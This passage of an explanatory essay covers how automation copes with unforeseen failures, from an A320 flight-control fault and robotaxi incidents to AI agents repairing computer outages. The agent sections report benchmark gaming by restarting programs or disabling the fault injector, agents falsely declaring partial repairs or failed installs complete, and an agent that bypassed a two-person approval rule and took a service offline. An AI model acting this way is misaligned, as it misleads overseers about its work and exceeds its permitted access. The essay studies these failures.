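Designers could have built in better protection. The investigators mention checks on how quickly the angle can change or whether it makes sense given the aircraft's pitch. Airbus had introduced this weakness in the early 1990s while correcting an earlier problem with the same calculation. The ATSB thought that engineers could probably have found it by systematically trying every kind of input, especially when the program switched modes. They wouldn't have needed to know why a sensor might produce two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

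Ordinary experience was unlikely to reveal the problem. This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. That rate was within the accepted limit for a failure that might seriously injure people but was unlikely to destroy the aircraft. The record doesn't include the number of stalls the same protection prevented.

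### The A320 recall

A similar event occurred on 30 October 2025. JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes American accident records. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* adds that the autopilot corrected the movement after four or five seconds. So the autopilot corrected a problem that another part of the automation had probably caused.

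The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer, or ELAC, which helps control pitch and roll. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, but the BEA's preliminary notice mentions that the dive probably happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that the passengers cite this difference and allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such switches. The two explanations may be compatible, since corrupted data in one computer could cause a switch to another. The record on NTSB Reports lists the American investigation as still open and describes the software's design as a possible contributing factor.

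Regulators took the event more seriously than the small loss of height might suggest. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), from the European aviation safety agency (EASA), warns that in the worst case a similar movement could put more stress on the aircraft than its structure can take. A very large number of aircraft might also have needed the fix, as Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) put the fleet at about 6,000. Unlike a pilot's mistake, which normally affects one aircraft, a fault in shared software can affect thousands at once.

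But shared software can also be corrected everywhere at once. EASA ordered airlines to replace the affected version, L104, with L103+ before an aircraft next carried passengers. For newer aircraft this essentially meant undoing a recent update, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Some older aircraft needed new hardware. Reverting to the earlier version was a kind of fallback, and it let the aircraft return to service before investigators had established exactly what happened on Flight 1230.

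## How do driverless cars behave in situations they were not trained for?

An autopilot follows rules engineers wrote, but a driverless car learns much of its behaviour from examples. It may therefore respond sensibly to a scene no engineer imagined, or fail in a way engineers cannot trace to a particular rule. Driverless taxis are the largest field test of how such cars handle unforeseen situations. By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had logged 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

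### Learning from examples

The learned parts of a driverless car are *neural networks*, programs that contain millions of adjustable numbers. To train one to recognise pedestrians, engineers give it many labelled scenes, and after each batch a procedure changes the numbers slightly to reduce the network's errors. The trained network responds to combinations of features, such as an upright outline and moving legs, so it can usually recognise a person carrying a ladder even if the training scenes included no ladders. This is called *generalisation*. Other networks predict how people and vehicles will move, and other software, either learned or written by hand, chooses the car's path.

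Generalisation works best for new mixtures of familiar features. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those in the system's training data. The network still produces an answer for such an input. If its only options are car, cyclist and pedestrian, it has to divide 100% of the probability between them even when the object is a sofa, and it may well assign 97% to one of them. A high percentage is therefore poor evidence that the scene is familiar.

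### Scoring unfamiliarity

Engineers can add a detector that scores how unusual each input is. One common score, the *Mahalanobis distance*, measures how far an input's features are from the training average, allowing for features that normally rise and fall together. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied it to the features inside neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

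Suppose that a detector uses only two features, the speed of the traffic (x) and the gap between vehicles (y). Each is measured in standard deviations above or below its average. Fast traffic usually leaves longer gaps, so the two have a correlation ρ of 0.9. The squared distance is

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

For fast traffic with long gaps (x = 1.5, y = 1.5), D² is 0.45 / 0.19, or about 2.4. For equally fast traffic with short gaps (x = 1.5, y = −1.5), it is 8.55 / 0.19 = 45. If the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, only 1% of ordinary scenes score above 9.2, so a detector with that threshold accepts the first scene and flags the second. Neither the speed nor the gap in the second scene is unusual by itself, but the combination is, and the detector flags it even though nobody listed it in advance.

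False alarms are a bigger problem than this example suggests. Suppose that one scene in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes and 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 scenes, it would flag an average of about 1,000 ordinary ones and one unfamiliar one. A car that stopped for every alarm would stop too often to be useful. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of stops, but the detector would miss more unfamiliar scenes. It also can't detect anything that the network's features don't capture.

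### When detection cannot be learned

Better engineering can improve these trade-offs, but only up to a point. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detector can guarantee results better than chance unless its designers make assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs it will receive.

Suppose two towns have identical ordinary traffic, but a detector scores every unfamiliar scene above 20 in the first town and between 3 and 5 in the second. If the detector is trained only on ordinary scenes, it will end up with the same threshold in both towns. A threshold of 9.2 would catch every unfamiliar scene in the first town and none in the second. Lowering it to 3 would catch them all in both towns, but would also flag about 22% of ordinary scenes.

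In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked a related question, whether a detector given enough ordinary examples will always get close to the best performance possible for its type, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that it won't if unfamiliar inputs can overlap with ordinary ones. They also proved that, even without overlap, this guarantee is impossible for a broad class of detectors when the number of possible inputs is infinite. The guarantee becomes possible under stricter conditions, for example if there are finitely many possible inputs, no overlap, and a flexible enough detector.

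These results cover the worst case, so detectors may still be useful on real roads. But a detector that scores well on one collection of strange scenes isn't guaranteed to score well on the next. A person who had learned only from the same examples would face the same limit, so the results don't show that human drivers are better. People do have an advantage, though, because they know a great deal that they didn't learn by driving.

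### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, then dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet towards the kerb at 7.7 miles per hour. She was injured but survived.

The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes for the company. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind the decision to move:

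- The software failed to establish where the woman was. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it did not classify or track her.
- It misjudged which part of the car had hit her.
- It was wrong about the car's own position. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so it had no need to pull over.

Pulling over is normally a reasonable fallback after a minor collision because it gets the car out of traffic, but it was the wrong choice with a person under the car. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better. That seems likely, since someone who had just hit a pedestrian and could no longer see her would have a strong reason not to move the car. However, this comparison leaves out the first half of the accident, which a human driver caused.

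The car could have avoided dragging her, even without understanding what had happened, if it had followed a rule to stay still after any possible contact with a person until somebody had checked. That rule would also sometimes leave a car blocking a road for no good reason.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the regulator did so partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging when the two met the morning after the accident. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

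### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo's cars cautiously treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. A car may also request confirmation from a remote worker that it can proceed, and it waits for the reply. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

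| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | Some traffic lights go dark. Waymo's cars cross these junctions without notable trouble. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins calling cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and replies slow down. |
| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo then blocks. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. |
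| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked buses or other public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

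The individual cars mostly coped. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dark signals were a familiar input with a planned response, so a detector that scored one scene at a time might have flagged nothing unusual. The new condition was the number of cars requesting help at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

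A small increase in requests can be enough to cause this. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. They keep up easily at 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one in line will wait 15 minutes. Stalled cars also get in one another's way. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

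Human drivers could cross without asking a help desk for permission, so they couldn't overload one. But the city still had gridlock, and police had to direct traffic at some junctions. Nobody has compared how well people and Waymo's cars crossed the same dark junctions.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After December, it let staff mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. It also added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but its representative couldn't say how many people it had added, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). At the time, it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. The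 representative also declined to commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into Waymo's software.

These changes should help in the next power cut, but they are fairly specific to that problem. An earthquake could also block roads and cut the phone connections that remote workers depend on. An alert for any sudden rise in requests, whatever the cause, would cover more situations than an alert for dark signals. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

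### More failures in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on the streets of Wuhan at about the same time. Some stalled on elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Police gave only "system failure" as the cause (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), so it is unclear whether an unfamiliar situation caused it. China then suspended new licences for driverless vehicles, which also affected Baidu's competitors (Bloomberg, *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage*, 2026).

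Waymo's main trouble that year was with road works. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites, according to Miller (2026) in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*. Starting 11 November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101. The regulator cited repeated incursions despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country.

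A few days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo was still working to fix. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators were also examining why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations happened after a software update that was supposed to prevent them.

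Road works and school buses are foreseeable hazards, and Waymo had already tried to correct its cars' problems with both. The failures suggest that a learned system can have trouble with new versions of a known hazard, much as the Boeing 747 pilots did when a practised emergency looked different. Correcting a whole fleet at once, as airlines did with the A320, helps only if the correction works on closures and buses that differ from those used in testing. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway closures.

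### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Those incidents are a small part of Waymo's driving, and the overall record is very good. Waymo publishes these rates for its 271.3 million driverless miles:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
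| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The rates for human drivers come from police reports in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and they raise the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported. They count Waymo's crashes regardless of who was at fault.

An independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found a smaller but still large advantage. It used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. Companies have to report many scrapes that an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer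 in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)).

The study's result depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to keep. But even if they had kept twice as many, the rate would still have been 36% below that of human drivers. The comparison probably favoured human drivers, because they fail to report about half of their crashes.

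Other criticisms matter more for unforeseen states. Waymo's figures leave out freeways, where its cars had trouble with closures. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, while the old argument is about an alert person who can improvise. Waymo's cars also haven't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three over that distance. IIHS, the insurers' research institute behind the independent study, adds that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

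A safety record averaged over all miles mostly reflects ordinary driving. A driverless car could do much worse than people in one strange situation per million miles and still have a far better record, because it never gets drunk or looks at a phone. However, Waymo argues that its fleet has hundreds of human lifetimes of driving experience, including simulated driving, so it regularly meets situations that would be new to an individual driver.

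### Safer on average, but failing together

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, and each needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, ten cars need help at any moment, and the chance that 30 or more need it at once is less than one in a million. A company might reasonably hire enough staff to help 30 cars at once.

If a city-wide power cut also leaves 30% of the cars needing help for six hours a year, about 300 cars will need help at once, ten times as many as the staff can handle. Yet this common-cause failure raises the average share of time that a car needs help over the whole year only from 1% to 1.02%.

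By Waymo's figures, its cars had about 182 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,023. If a faulty update caused 500 more in one city in one afternoon, the fleet would still have a better record than human drivers, but the crashes would overwhelm the city's hospitals.

A good crash rate can't rule out such an event either. The 271.3 million miles include a huge number of pedestrians stepping into the road, but only a handful of large power cuts and no major earthquake. For a condition that affects every car at once, the useful sample size is the number of times it has happened, not the number of miles. Crash statistics also leave out some of the harm, such as the ambulance's 40-minute delay in San Francisco.

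Human drivers can fail together too, for example when fog causes a pile-up, but they don't share software or depend on the same remote staff. A company can reduce the risk from updates by trying each one on a few cars first. That wouldn't have helped in the power cut, because every car already had the weakness it exposed.

### Simulating rare events

Companies can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to happen on the road. A simulator can produce thousands of versions of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, which engineers can use for training and testing. In February 2026, Waymo described a simulator that can generate much stranger scenes, including a tornado and an elephant in the road.

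To estimate a crash rate this way, engineers can make a rare event artificially common and then correct for it, which is called *importance sampling*. Suppose that a certain event happens on one trip in a million. Engineers simulate 100,000 trips but make the event occur on one in 100, so it occurs about 1,000 times. If the car crashes in 50 of those, the estimated rate on real roads is

(50 / 100,000) × (0.000001 / 0.01) = 0.00000005

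or one crash per 20 million trips. Without the adjustment, the engineers would have to simulate 20 million trips to expect even one crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

If the event happens ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. An event missing from the simulator adds nothing to the estimate.

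Recreating real accidents avoids having to imagine them, but it introduces a different bias because it includes only situations in which people failed. Waymo simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations didn't include situations that people handle easily and a driverless car might not, such as staying still when someone is trapped underneath.

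A simulation's scope matters as much as the number of events in it. Engineers could have simulated one car at one dark junction 7,000 times and concluded that Waymo was ready for a power cut. To find the real weakness, they would have had to include hundreds of cars, the remote staff, the time each answer took and the emergency hotline. San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies test their emergency plans with city agencies, first in a tabletop exercise and then, if an agency requests it, on the road.

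## Can AI agents diagnose and repair unfamiliar faults?

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next action. Engineers don't have to describe every part and failure beforehand, as they did for the diagnosis program on Deep Space 1. The model has learned about computer systems from a large amount of text, and the agent can inspect a system it hasn't encountered before. Agents are therefore the most direct challenge to the claim that machines can't work out how to respond to a new combination of failures. Most of the evidence comes from computer services, where companies already sell agents that respond to outages.

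### How engineers find the cause of an outage

*Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* provides a human baseline. It examines four incidents at web companies, mainly through the engineers' chat logs, and describes two in detail.

In one incident, a website and several systems behind it became slow before dawn. Engineers switched between two nearly identical groups of servers, suspecting that one was at fault, but soon dropped the idea. Some then blamed the software that keeps frequently used data in memory, while others suspected the network. A network engineer with access to better measurements found unusually heavy traffic between the company's two data centres. About an hour into the incident, somebody remembered that the backups had been changed earlier that week so that each data centre sent its backups to the other. The weekly backup was filling a link that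 the website also needed. The engineers reversed the change.

In the other incident, a small fraction of requests disappeared without appearing in the usual logs. Engineers had recently added a rule that diverted some traffic to test machines, but removing those machines didn't help. The errors stopped after a network engineer found an older rule on the same servers and removed both. The new rule had apparently reactivated the old one, which sent requests to a machine that no longer existed. Nobody could say for certain why the two rules had affected each other.

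In both cases the engineers acted on some wrong explanations and needed a colleague who could see a different part of the system. When requests went missing, they repaired the fault before they fully understood it. The four incidents show that a person's diagnosis can be slow and incomplete even when the repair works, but they are too few to show how often engineers succeed.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

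A much larger outage hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the programs that maintain the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect, so that the work continues if a copy fails. The outage began like this:

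1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its out-of-date check, replaced the new plan with its own old one.
4. The other Enactor deleted that plan because it was so old. DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia now led nowhere, and none of the Enactors could apply another plan.

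As in the Fermi reactor, where a safety feature blocked the coolant, equipment meant to improve reliability helped cause the failure. Engineers then had to deal with a series of further problems:

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:48 | DynamoDB's address record becomes empty. |
| 00:38 | Engineers identify the address record as the source. |
| 01:15 | Temporary fixes restore some internal services and the tools that engineers need for the recovery. |
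| 02:25 | Engineers finish restoring the addresses. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers tries to renew contact with all of them, but the attempts time out and join the queue again. |
| 04:14 | After trying several other measures, engineers limit incoming work and restart selected machines. |
| 05:28 | The software is back in contact with all the servers, but new virtual machines have to wait for their network connections. |
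| 06:52 | Monitoring detects that automatic health checks are failing on healthy equipment, which automation then removes from service. |
| 09:36 | Engineers switch off the automatic removal. |
| 14:20 | The outage ends. |

AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for the server-management problem, so the recovery is good evidence that people can repair a failure their procedures don't cover. But the repair took people at AWS three hours after they restored the addresses, and their earlier measures presumably didn't work. Automation started the outage and then made it worse by removing healthy equipment.

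### What an agent sees and does

Researchers test agents by deliberately breaking a working copy of a computer service. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, built 90 such problems. In one, a social network has two faults. A wrong setting keeps a monitoring program from starting, which users don't notice. A wrong *port*, the number that directs messages to the right program on a machine, cuts off the service that supplies user IDs, so requests fail. An agent might handle it like this:

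1. **Detect.** It sees that user requests are failing.
2. **Localise.** It follows the failed requests through the system to the user-ID service.
3. **Find the cause.** It reads the service's settings and finds the wrong port.
4. **Repair.** It corrects the port and restarts the service.
5. **Verify.** It sends new requests, then looks for anything else that is wrong and finds the monitoring program.

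The agents could read measurements, logs and records of individual requests, and could run commands in Kubernetes, the software that starts and connects the service's programs. They typically ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before changing anything.

Agents often mistook the first plausible oddity for the main fault. Sometimes they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit the oddity they were pursuing. The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake.

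### How the benchmarks score a repair

The scoring matters because a broken system can look healthy. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, compare their own benchmark with earlier ones, including these four:

| Benchmark | Problems | The agent's job | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 | Find the cause in recorded data | The cause is correct |
| AIOpsLab | 48 | Detect, diagnose and repair | For repairs, every service is running afterwards |
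| ITBench | 42 | Diagnose and repair | For repairs, the alert clears |
| SREGym | 90 | Diagnose and repair | The diagnosis is correct, the fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | Repair | The service recovers, the repair lasts and the agent changes nothing outside its permitted scope |

Checking that an alert has cleared is a weak test of whether an agent has repaired a fault. Clark and colleagues report that an agent could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, without correcting the fault. In ITBench and AIOpsLab, an agent could also find and switch off the program that created the fault for the test.

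Recorded data prevent such tricks, but the agent can't experiment. In ITBench-AA, a version of ITBench that uses recorded incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, according to a post on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.5 scored 46% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Agents lose points for naming extra causes, and some that investigated for longer did worse because they listed symptoms as causes.

### Are the faults new?

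SREGym comes closest to a test of unfamiliar failures. Of its 90 problems, 34 come from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and 13 involve types of failure that those benchmarks lack, such as faults in a disk or several interacting faults. Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem. These are the results without added distractions:

| Agent and model | Diagnosed and repaired, older problems | Diagnosed and repaired, new types | Repaired, older problems | Repaired, new types |
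|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% | 71.6% | 74.4% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% | 83.3% | 59.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% | 66.7% | 41.0% |

All three agents did much worse on new types of failure when they had to get both the diagnosis and the repair right. But Claude Code repaired new types about as often as older ones, so its problem was diagnosing them. Across the agents, between 22% and 62% of repairs succeeded after a wrong diagnosis, partly because the agents kept watching the system and trying other things. Understanding the fault would be more satisfying, but users mainly need the service to work again.

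The figures for new types are also imprecise, because they come from only 39 runs per agent. When the researchers added unrelated disturbances, Claude Code's combined score on those problems rose from 28.2% to 48.7%. Distractions probably don't help an agent that much, so chance may explain much of the increase.

Some failures were too hard for any of the agents. When disk reads failed intermittently, the agents blamed the application and never examined the disk. In another problem, a brief overload made requests time out, and the service then retried so many requests that it stayed overloaded. The agents usually noticed the bad timeout settings, but none identified both the settings and the shortage of computing capacity that together kept the failure going. The AWS engineers stopped a similar self-sustaining overload.

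"New" here means new to the benchmark. Disk errors and self-sustaining overloads appear in published research, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of them. The researchers also had to imagine each failure before they could inject it. An agent that repairs such a failure without instructions still disproves the simple version of the old claim, since nobody programmed the response into it. But the results don't show how agents would handle a failure mechanism that nobody has described.

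Unpublished games are one way to test agents on something new to them. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puts a person or an AI agent into a simple game without explaining the rules or the goal, and compares how many actions each needs. This tests whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar system by experimenting, which is part of an engineer's job. The games don't include the risks of experimenting on a real system, where a bad move could delete a customer's data.

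### Newer models and combined faults

Fu and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026. Each agent had an hour to repair a running application, such as an online shop or a workplace chat service. The researchers then kept sending it traffic for three minutes to check whether it had recovered, and restarted it or triggered the fault again to check whether the repair would last.

GPT-6 Astra had the best result, about 64%, at one of its higher reasoning settings. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 passed 37% and 36% of the time, so scores can become out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since.

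Twelve of the 20 tasks contained more than one fault, which makes them the best evidence here about combinations. Agents passed 31% of the runs on these tasks and 48% of the runs on tasks with a single fault. The two groups also used different applications in different proportions, so the extra faults may not explain the whole gap. Still, the recorded actions show how combinations caused trouble:

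| What the agent did on tasks with several faults | Runs | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Made every change in the reference repair | 964 | 53% |
| Made only some of the changes | 595 | 2.5% |
| Made none of them | 220 | 0% |

In 549 of the 595 partial repairs, the agent declared the job complete. It had usually fixed a real fault but failed to notice that another remained.

Agents often failed a run even after fully repairing the fault. Some stopped while a backlog was still clearing or before removing duplicate records that the fault had created. Others made the right changes and then spoiled them by continuing to adjust settings. More reasoning helped little, with eight models passing 39% of runs at their lowest reasoning setting and 44% at their highest.

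An AI agent can locate a fault and still fail to find a valid repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on faults in the system that looks up internet addresses. The models located the affected service in 88% to 100% of cases but never proposed a valid repair. By contrast, they always proposed a valid repair for an overloaded processor.

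Few benchmarks compare agents with people, but DBA-Bench does so on 106 database problems. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 99 of them (93.4%), while the best automated system repaired 19 (17.9%). This is strong evidence that specialists were far ahead on database repair. The automated systems included agents built on GPT-5.5. However, the rapid improvement on Incident-Arena suggests that the gap may now be smaller. The DBA-Bench results also provide little evidence of how well an engineer who doesn't specialise in databases would do.

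### Sixty faults in an hour

Most benchmarks give the agent one incident and wait for it to finish. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead injected about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at a time. They removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. The agents received a stream of alerts and had to work out which ones belonged together. Every two minutes the agents started afresh, with access to their earlier notes.

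An agent earned a third of the credit for each fault by connecting it to the right alerts, another third by then locating it, and the last third by also repairing it in time. An agent that located every fault but repaired none would therefore score 67 out of 100. The best score was 41.3, and no system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A simple rule-based program came second with 33.5, ahead of most of the AI agents.

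Intervening was sometimes worse for users than doing nothing. One system built on the model Kimi K2.5 left them with 50% more degraded service than if nobody had intervened. The same system with GPT-5.6 Luna reduced the degradation slightly.

The agents did very poorly, but on an extremely demanding test. The AWS engineers took 50 minutes just to identify the source of their outage, so people might also have repaired very few faults within twelve minutes, though Tian and colleagues didn't test people. They also used cheaper models than the best ones in Incident-Arena, with a budget of less than $8 per run. The comparison with the rule-based program is fairer because the program faced the same faults as the agents. It suggests these agents' flexibility gave them little advantage when they had almost no time to use it.

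### Learning from earlier outages

Engineers improve with experience, whereas most agents begin each outage with no memory of the last one. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, built an agent that writes its own instructions. Suppose that a service fails because a settings file is missing. After repairing it, the agent does two things:

- It writes a *playbook* explaining how to confirm and repair a missing settings file. The playbook uses placeholders instead of the service's name, so it can apply to other services.
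- It writes a *detector*, a small program that looks for references to missing settings files. The detector runs without a language model and suggests the playbook if it finds one.

This lets the agent turn its own discoveries into conventional automation. It can also combine playbooks when several known faults occur together.

To test how well the lessons transfer, Li and colleagues let the agent learn from 50 incidents and then froze its memory. They then tested it on 30 incidents with familiar types of fault and 30 with types that were not in its training. They also tested an agent with the same language model but no memory on the same incidents.

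| Incidents | Agent | Diagnosed and repaired | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar faults | With memory | 60% | 282 seconds |
| Familiar faults | Without memory | 63.3% | 584 seconds |
| Unfamiliar faults | With memory | 56.7% | Similar to the agent without memory |
| Unfamiliar faults | Without memory | 56.7% | Similar to the agent with memory |

Memory made the agent about twice as fast on familiar faults but no better at solving unfamiliar ones, although 30 unfamiliar incidents are too few to rule out a modest benefit or harm. Encouragingly, when a detector suggested an irrelevant playbook in nine of those incidents, the agent checked it and rejected it. The faults were new to the agent's memory, but they came from SREGym, so they may not have been new to its language model.

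Experience can make an agent perform worse if the agent stores it badly. In a longer run of 200 incidents, Li and colleagues let another version of the agent search summaries and full records of its past incidents. It solved only 31.8%, while the agent without memory solved 62.7% and the agent with playbooks solved 65.4%. Once an old incident seemed relevant, the agent that searched past incidents tended to pursue the same explanation even when later evidence pointed to a different one.

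### Does an agent know when it doesn't know?

An engineer who can't explain a fault can call a colleague, as the engineers in the web incidents did. An agent can ask for help only if it recognises that it's stuck. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Each rate below is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

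| Model | Guessed instead of admitting ignorance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The one with a guessing rate of 59% would give about 18 wrong answers and admit ignorance on the other 12 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% would give about one wrong answer.

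A model with a low rate isn't necessarily better at finding faults, since it may also decline questions it could have answered. The test covers factual knowledge, while an agent investigating an outage can check its guesses against the system. But the wide range of rates means that language models aren't inevitably overconfident.

The outage tests show that checking doesn't always correct a mistaken belief. In Incident-Arena, agents declared some partial repairs complete. Li and colleagues found the same problem when agents had to install 11 applications from source code. Working alone, the agent claimed success every time, but only four applications worked. When the researchers had a separate agent judge success, all 11 worked. The separate agent used the same language model, so part of the problem was apparently having one agent both do the work and judge it.

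### What the tests leave out

All the live benchmarks use systems that researchers can delete and rebuild, so a wrong command only ruins a test run, whereas a wrong valve movement in a chemical plant could kill someone. Agents in real use have already seriously damaged computer services. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, used an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. It took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

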